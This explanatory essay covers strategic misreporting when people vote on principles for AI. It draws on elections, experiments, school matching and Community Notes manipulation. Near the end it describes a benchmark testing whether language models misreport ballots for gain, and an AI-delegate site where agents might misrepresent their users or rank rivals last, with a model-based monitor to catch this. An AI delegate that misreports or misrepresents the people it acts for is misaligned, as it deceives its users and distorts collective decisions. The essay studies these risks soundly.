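Whether to publish the ratings and the rule is a harder choice. X releases its ratings after 48 hours, and this data helps a manipulator work out how the algorithm models each account. The data also allowed all three research teams to study the system, and one of the studies led to a new defence. A developer that hid its rule might prevent some misreporting, but participants would have to trust the developer that their votes had counted.

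Bridging gives a small group far more influence than a vote count would, but only if the software recognises it as a group. Polis finds at most five groups, and Community Notes uses a single scale. Neither gives special protection to a religious minority that makes up 2% of participants and is split between left and right. Defences that give less weight to unusual raters may reduce the minority's influence further.

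### Would the results hold for principles for AI?

A developer that recruits its own participants is much better protected than X. Outsiders can't join a panel of 1,000 people that a survey company has selected by opening ten accounts, so the estimate of $30 doesn't apply. Polis also chooses which statement to show each person next, which makes it harder for a coalition to concentrate on one target. This resembles X's sampling defence, except that it applies to every vote.

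Participants on such a panel could still lie, alone or together. The simulations by Truong and colleagues are more relevant here than the cost of fake accounts, because they concern the share of raters who lie. Five per cent of a panel of 1,000 is only 50 people, but to coordinate they would have to find each other, and most panel members never meet.

The small number of votes per statement is a bigger worry. In the 2023 exercise, participants cast an average of about 34 votes per submitted statement. Suppose a statement gets 17 votes from each of two groups, and 15 people in each group agree. Its score is (16/19)², or 0.71, just below the cut-off of 0.723 that the organisers eventually used. If one person switches to "agree", the score rises to 0.75 and the statement passes. This was hard to exploit deliberately because nobody could have known the cut-off in advance, but it would be easier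 in a repeat of the exercise with a published cut-off.

Raters on X also have less motive to vote falsely than participants voting on statements that compete for a limited number of places. A note on X passes or fails by its own score, so a rater usually gains nothing by giving a bad rating to a note they want people to see.

Defences that rely on a rater's record of good judgment work less well for aggregating values than for rating notes. Two people who disagree about politics can often agree that a note gives the correct date of a speech, so it makes sense to measure how well each rater recognises good notes. But they may have no shared standard for whether a chatbot should help someone write a will without a lawyer. Weighting people by their agreement with the consensus would then penalise honest dissent, as Hao and Duan's method would.

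Mistakes would also last longer than on X, where a bad note that reaches the public attracts new ratings and may disappear within days. Once a model has been trained on a bad principle, its users may never learn which principle caused the behaviour they object to. A developer could copy X's second check by putting the winning statements to a fresh random sample before training. This would cost little, and a coalition in the first panel would have no influence over the second.

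Even when people vote honestly, a bridging rule can leave a developer without guidance on the questions where the developer needs it most. If nine tenths of one group and one tenth of the other support a statement, its score is about 0.09, and so is the score of the opposite statement, so neither will make the list. Ovadya and Thorburn worry that bridging will favour bland material, such as cat videos, and that people on the left and right may bridge their differences through a shared prejudice against a third group. A principle such as "be respectful" would pass easily but give a chatbot very little guidance on abortion or gun control. The developer would have to decide how to handle those subjects itself, and the participants' votes, honest or not, would make no difference.

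## How often people misreport in practice

The theorems show that somebody can gain by lying, but not how many real people misreport when they get the chance. The simulations by Truong and colleagues don't show this either, because the researchers chose how many raters would lie. Most of the evidence on this comes from elections, experiments, school admissions and rating websites, and very little from consultations about AI.

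### Elections

Many people who are willing to vote strategically never need to, because their favourite is already a front-runner. Suppose the developer had settled the painkiller question by plurality. With honest votes, the full answer gets 48, the warning 40 and refusal 12. Now suppose all 100 participants are strategic voters, ready to abandon a favourite that can't win. Only the 12 supporters of refusal have a reason to misreport, and if they vote for the warning instead, it wins by 52 to 48.

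*Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe, 2013) estimates from the results of a Japanese general election that between 63% and 85% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of those strategic voters chose someone other than their favourite. Its model compares similar municipalities in districts where different candidates have a realistic chance of winning. If everyone voted sincerely, these municipalities would vote in much the same way, apart from differences between the candidates themselves.

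Germany gives each voter two votes, one for a local candidate and one for a party list. Supporters of a small party have a reason to abandon its local candidate, who will almost certainly lose, but much less reason to abandon its list, because list votes largely determine the parties' shares of seats. Spenkuch (2018), in *Expressive vs. Strategic Voters*, used this difference to test whether people vote strategically or sincerely, and found that the results fit neither a theory in which everyone votes strategically nor one in which everyone votes sincerely.

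*Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of US primaries by Abramson and colleagues that found obvious strategic behaviour in about 13% of voters. That was only slightly more than the share who seemed to vote at random, which shows how hard it is to tell a strategic vote from a careless one.

Eggers and Vivyan (2020), in *Who Votes More Strategically?*, compared British voters' stated preferences with their votes and found that older people were more strategic than younger ones, and richer people more than poorer ones. Education made little difference. Older and richer people are also more likely to vote, so a rule that rewards strategic votes may give extra influence to people who already have more than their share.

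Ranked ballots probably weaken the temptation to misreport. Using preferences from election surveys in many countries, Eggers and Nowacki (2024) found in *Susceptibility to Strategic Voting* that voters generally had less to gain from a strategic vote under instant runoff than under plurality. The study measured incentives, so it doesn't show how people would have filled in their ballots.

A developer can't assume that the low Japanese figure applies under every voting rule. Under plurality, only people whose favourite has no real chance of winning have much reason to misreport. Under the Borda count, supporters of a front-runner can also gain by ranking its main rival lower than they honestly would. In the painkiller vote, 88 people have a possible motive to misreport under Borda, compared with 12 under plurality.

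### Experiments with polls

In an experiment, researchers can assign the preferences that they can't see in real voters. Fairstein and colleagues analysed data from an online experiment by Tal, Meir and Gal in which 595 people each voted in up to 20 rounds. In every round, participants saw a poll and then voted for one of three candidates under plurality. They earned 10 cents if their assigned favourite won, 5 cents if their second choice won and nothing otherwise.

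Between 10% and 15% of the participants always voted for their favourite. About 40% often switched to their second choice when their favourite came last in the poll, but otherwise voted honestly. The remaining half or so did the same, but also tended to vote for their second choice whenever it led the poll, even if their favourite was running second. Switching in that case couldn't earn them any money. Between 5% and 10% of all participants repeatedly chose a candidate when another was both better for them and higher in the poll.

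So a large majority abandoned their favourite at least some of the time, for a difference of a few cents. But the participants cared about these candidates only because of the payment. Someone who thinks a chatbot should never give out drug doses may be much less willing to vote for a policy that allows it.

Fairstein and colleagues could predict these votes best with a rule of thumb that multiplies how much a voter likes a candidate by how well the candidate is doing:

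attraction = (value of the candidate)^α × (attainability)^(2 − α)

attainability = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(poll share − 1/m)))

Here m is the number of candidates, β measures how strongly the voter reacts to gaps in the poll, and α measures how much weight the voter gives their own preferences. The voter is always honest when α is 2 and always backs the leader when α is 0.

Suppose the poll gives a voter's favourite 20%, their second choice 45% and their last choice 35%, and β is 10. The favourite's attainability is then about 0.21 and the second choice's is about 0.76. If α is 1, the favourite scores 10 × 0.21 = 2.1 and the second choice scores 5 × 0.76 = 3.8, so the voter switches to the second choice. If α is 1.8, the scores are about 46 and 17, so the voter stays with the favourite.

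This rule predicted votes better than a model in which people work out the odds of casting the deciding vote and maximise their expected winnings. People seem to react to who is ahead, whether or not it makes sense to. Fairstein and colleagues also cite group experiments in which strategic voting increased as participants learned more about what the others wanted. A developer that shows running totals is therefore likely to get more misreports than one that hides them until voting ends.

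How often people vote strategically also depends on the voting rule. In *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010) assigned laboratory participants positions on a line and had them vote under four rules. The theory of rational strategic voting predicted their choices well under plurality and approval voting, but poorly in two-round elections, where they relied on simple rules of thumb. Participants mostly voted sincerely under the single transferable vote, the family that includes instant runoff, apparently because working out a strategic vote was too hard.

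The difficulty people have in finding a lie that helps them therefore seems to protect some rules in practice. A computer could find such a lie by trying every ranking, so this protection may not last if people start asking computers for help.

### Lying when honesty is best

Some people misreport even when a rule gives them no reason to. Deferred acceptance, a method for matching students to schools or workers to jobs, is strategyproof for applicants. Each applicant first applies to their top choice. Each school provisionally keeps the best applicants it can fit and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice and may displace someone there. Applicants therefore don't lose a place at their second choice by applying to their first.

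In Israel, a match of this kind assigns students to graduate programmes in psychology, and some programmes offer the same place with or without a scholarship. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021), in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, found that roughly a fifth of applicants either ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one off their list. Hardly anyone prefers less money for the same place. Perhaps these applicants thought that asking for a scholarship would hurt their chances, but under this rule it couldn't.

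A review by Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues (2017), *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?*, found substantial misreporting under deferred acceptance in several countries. Misreporting was more common among people with lower measured cognitive ability and among those who expected stronger competition.

The same kind of mistake could occur in a vote on how cautious a chatbot should be. In the earlier median example, people's ideal levels are 20, 30, 40, 70 and 90. If the person at 70 exaggerates, the median stays at 40. But if the person at 40 reports 0, expecting everyone else to exaggerate, the median falls to 30, which is worse for that person than the result of reporting honestly.

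Rules that reward strategy can do more harm to people who don't understand them. Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, studied the method Boston used to assign school places until 2005. It filled each school first with children who had ranked it first, and considered second choices only if places remained. Suppose a girl prefers school X but has the highest priority at school Y. If she lists X first and doesn't get in, Y may already be full of children with lower priority who listed it first. She would have gotten a place at Y if she had falsely listed it first.

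Some Boston parents had worked out that they could gain by misreporting their preferences under the city's former school assignment method, and they advised each other on which schools to list. Pathak and Sönmez show that under such a method, honest families effectively lose their priority to strategic ones. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer a strategyproof rule even if few people misreport, because those few may gain at the expense of participants who answer honestly.

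*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposes a stricter standard that doesn't require people to work out what everyone else might do. Honesty is obviously best if, at the point where an honest and a dishonest plan first differ, even the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of lying. In one of Li's experiments, people received prizes in order of priority. When they submitted complete rankings in advance, roughly a third of the games ended differently than they would have if everyone had been honest. When they took turns picking from the remaining prizes, fewer than one in ten games did, though the incentives were the same.

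The median vote fails Li's test if everyone reports at once. The person at 40 can be honest and get 0, if all the others report 0, or lie and get 40, if all the others report 40. Drawing one participant by lot and asking only that person to choose makes it obvious that honesty is best, but it brings back the welfare losses of random dictatorship. A remedy without those losses might be to explain the median with examples and let people try it before they vote, although the Israeli evidence suggests that an explanation won't convince everyone.

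### Coordinated ratings in the 2024 UK election

People also have real political reasons to misreport on Community Notes, whose bridging algorithm publishes notes that raters from different sides find helpful. The investigative outlet Indicator analysed ratings from the 2024 UK election and found that five accounts had worked together against corrective notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts linked to the Conservative Party.

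The five accounts rated 97% of the corrective notes on these posts as unhelpful. They also wrote their own notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. Notes on the 84 posts were removed from display more often than usual, though the campaign failed in some cases. Indicator thinks the campaign may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

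It is hard to tell how many notes the campaign removed, because many disappear anyway. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Once a note becomes visible, many more people rate it, and they tend to vote for or against it depending on whether they usually agree with its writer. This polarisation can remove a note without any coordination.

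It is also unclear which posts Sunak's should be compared with. Chuai and colleagues found that notes disappeared more often from political posts and from posts by influential users, which would make heavy losses on Sunak's posts less surprising. They also found that notes disappeared less often from posts by right-leaning authors than from posts by left-leaning ones, which would make heavy losses more surprising. A convincing estimate would compare the 84 posts with similar posts that the five accounts had left alone.

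Selvam and colleagues found that a few hostile ratings can push many good notes below the threshold, so it is plausible that five accounts were enough. Nobody has established who ran the accounts, and neither the party nor X answered Indicator's questions.

It is also unclear whether the five were misreporting. Some of their objections to the notes had merit, according to Indicator, and a committed Conservative might sincerely find nearly every note on Sunak's posts unhelpful. The identical wording is good evidence that the accounts coordinated, but people can coordinate honest votes. To show that the ratings were false, an investigator would need other evidence, such as private messages or a record of the same accounts approving similar notes on other parties' posts.

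### When raters need to agree to keep their influence

In September 2022, Community Notes introduced a score called Rating Impact. Contributors gain points when their rating of a note matches its final status and lose points when it doesn't, and newcomers need a minimum score before they can write notes. The score was meant to give influence to people with a good record, but it also gives contributors a reason to hide their view when they disagree with the result they expect.

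In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in X's public data from June 2022 to May 2023. They used the platform's algorithm to place raters on its scale of outlook based on their ratings, treated the larger group as the majority, and compared behaviour before and after 1 October 2022.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
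| Average distance of minority raters from the centre of the scale | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between shared outlook and favourable ratings, among 1,202 people active in both periods | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became "helpful" | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became "helpful" | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The third row is the most useful because it compares the same people before and after the change. Their ratings at first depended heavily on whether they shared a note's outlook, and later much less so. A fall that large would be unlikely to occur by chance. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, which suggests that some people kept quiet, while others may have conformed.

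Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the results as consistent with strategic rating, and the data can't support a stronger claim. The new policy applied to every contributor at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. X also relaxed its definition of "helpful" around then, which raised the figures in the last two rows. Elon Musk bought the company later that October, and new contributors were joining. The algorithm places each person relative to everyone else, so an influx of newcomers can shift people whose opinions haven't changed. Some raters may also have become less partisan with experience.

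Rating Impact rewards raters for agreeing with a note's final status, which depends on both sides under a bridging rule. A minority rater who rejects a note that appeals only to the majority will therefore often agree with the result. This gives raters less incentive to follow the majority than they would have if X simply counted votes.

Alimohammadi and colleagues use a simple model to explain what conformity would do to the scores. A rater has a private opinion of a note and an expectation of how the platform will judge it, and loses something for departing from either. If both losses grow with the square of the distance, the best report is a weighted average:

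report = ρ × private opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the rater gives to their own opinion. Suppose someone would privately rate a note 0.2 out of 1 but expects the platform to settle on 0.8. With ρ at 0.75, they report 0.35. If the topic is more contentious and they worry more about being out of step, ρ might be 0.5 and the report also 0.5. The platform sees a lukewarm rating and can't tell that it came from a critic. If ρ is 1 for everyone, the algorithm can recover how helpful each note is, given enough ratings and some assumptions about how people differ. With conformity its estimates are biased.

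This misreport differs slightly from burying a rival. The rater gives up some influence now to keep the right to influence later decisions. They aren't trying to change the result for this note and may even help a note they dislike. Hao and Duan's drivers also care about future influence, but road detectors check their reports, so they benefit from reporting honestly.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by consistency, giving more weight to people whose ratings stay close to what the platform's formula predicts for them. Someone who always disagrees with the majority in the same way would keep their influence. On data from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the average error by about 6%.

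However, Goyal and colleagues found that the most predictable raters tend to be the most partisan. The proposal may therefore replace a reward for following the expected result with a reward for following the party line, and better predictions wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Language models that help people vote

If people vote honestly under complicated rules partly because they find those rules hard to manipulate, chatbots could remove that protection. A participant could describe the options, the rule and the latest poll to a chatbot and ask which ballot would serve them best.

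*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether language models can find misreports that would get them a better winner. The test contains 600 small elections with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff or the Copeland rule. The model receives a set of preferences and sees the other four ballots. A misreport that helps the model exists in only half the elections. A program checks the model's answer by trying every ballot the model could have cast.

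The test also varies the instructions. One version tells the model to vote according to its preferences, and another tells it to use any valid ballot to get the best winner it can. A third reminds it that honest voting matters, and a fourth gives it the role of an expert in voting theory.

The 2026 paper reports no results for language models. It gives only baselines, such as a voter who picks a ballot at random. When a profitable lie exists, this voter picks one 22% of the time. The rate is 13% under the Borda count and 30% under instant runoff, so when a profitable lie exists in such a tiny election, more of the possible ballots are profitable lies under instant runoff.

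A study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, summarised by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, suggests the opposite. The study used more than 100,000 small neural networks, trained to manipulate elections of 5 to 21 voters with only limited information. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count comparatively easily but had much more trouble with instant runoff. A random voter in the benchmark only has to hit on a ballot that works, whereas the networks had to judge from incomplete information which ballot was likely to work, as real participants usually must.

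A language model that can run code should be able to solve the benchmark's elections easily, because with five options there are at most 120 rankings to try. Whether it would choose to misreport is a more interesting question. It might vote honestly unless its user asks for the best result, or it might misreport as soon as it detects an opportunity. The benchmark's four sets of instructions could show this once somebody publishes results, but they wouldn't show how well a model does when it isn't given the other ballots.

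### Delegates that deliberate for their users

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of people who may not know that a given deliberation is happening. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views and later writes an opinion in their name. It can also propose a group statement, and it ranks all the agents' proposed statements. The site then uses the Schulze method to pick the winner. At the time of the study, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

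The first problem Low and colleagues found, which did not involve lying, was that agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they first interviewed the user about the topic. On a measure of text similarity where 1 means the same meaning, opinions in the same deliberation scored 0.745 on average when written without an interview and 0.649 when written after one, although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes on a user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

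If the agents fall back on the language model's own views, their errors will all point in the same direction. The theory that a small coalition can't sway a large vote assumes that other people's reports vary independently, but reports from hundreds of copies of one model don't. Those reports could shift a result much as a coalition would, without any user intending it.

Delegation could also make deliberate misreporting easier, because users don't have to study the other participants or do the calculations themselves. On this site, agents can read all the opinions in a deliberation before they propose a statement, and they can revise their rankings later. Users may also connect their own agent, which could follow an instruction to rank a rival statement last. Low and colleagues also worry that an agent proposing a statement has conflicting aims, because it is trying both to express its user's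 view and to beat everyone else's statements.

The site has one check that an ordinary ballot lacks. A language model compares an agent's actions with its notes on the user, and each week the site emails the user to review the action most likely to misrepresent them. This could catch an agent that starts voting strategically on its own, but it won't stop a user who wants the agent to misreport or who lied in the interview.

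### Public exercises about AI

No published study seems to have measured how many people misreported in a public exercise to guide an AI system. Tessler and colleagues, who include designers of the Habermas Machine, write that the system assumes participants are sincere, and that false opinions could produce a group statement that doesn't reflect real common ground. They note that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use, even without understanding how it works. They call for researchers to attack the system deliberately, estimate how likely misreporting is, and look for ways to detect or discourage it. They also ask whether participants would still act in good faith if the political stakes were real.

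*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) includes a sample assessment of the Habermas Machine that reaches a similar view. It calls the system's robustness "not fully tested" and warns that a very extreme opinion might have more influence than a moderate one. It also says the system has few safeguards against coordinated false input, though the rounds of criticism and revision might help. The two assessments aren't fully independent, because Michiel Bakker, who helped design the system, is an author of both papers. Neither reports an experiment in which participants tried to cheat.

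Even almost perfect honesty in past exercises would be weak evidence of honesty in future ones, because past participants had so little to gain from misreporting. Ovadya and colleagues grade public involvement from level 0, where an organisation decides alone, to level 5, where it hands over a whole area of decisions, including the rules for making them. At level 1 the public's answers only inform the organisation. At level 2 they become policy unless the organisation vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance, and at level 3 they are binding.

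Anthropic's public constitution and Meta's forums on AI are both at level 1. Anthropic used the public principles mainly to train a research model, although it later used one of them in training a released model. Participants who wanted to change how millions of people's chatbots behave had no good reason to think that a false vote would do it, and they had no earlier round to learn from. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could be bound to a bad decision if it moves to a higher level before its process can withstand strategic behaviour.

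The online experiment showed that people may misreport even when little is at stake. Participants abandoned their favourites for 5 cents, but they could also see a poll and understood the voting rule. If a developer held a binding vote every year, published the rule and released the previous results, participants would have much the same information and a better reason to use it.

Before relying on such a vote, the developer could measure how much people misreport without working out which individuals lied. It could draw 1,000 people at random, split them into two equal groups, and tell one group that its ranking will decide a real policy and the other that its answers are for research only. If 10% of the research group and 15% of the deciding group put a popular compromise last, the gap of five percentage points would be more than twice the typical sampling error of about two points.

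Some of the gap could come from people thinking harder when their answers count, so the developer would also want to ask for their reasons. The first group's ranking would have to determine the policy, which means the company would have to give up the final decision on at least one question. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far kept that power.
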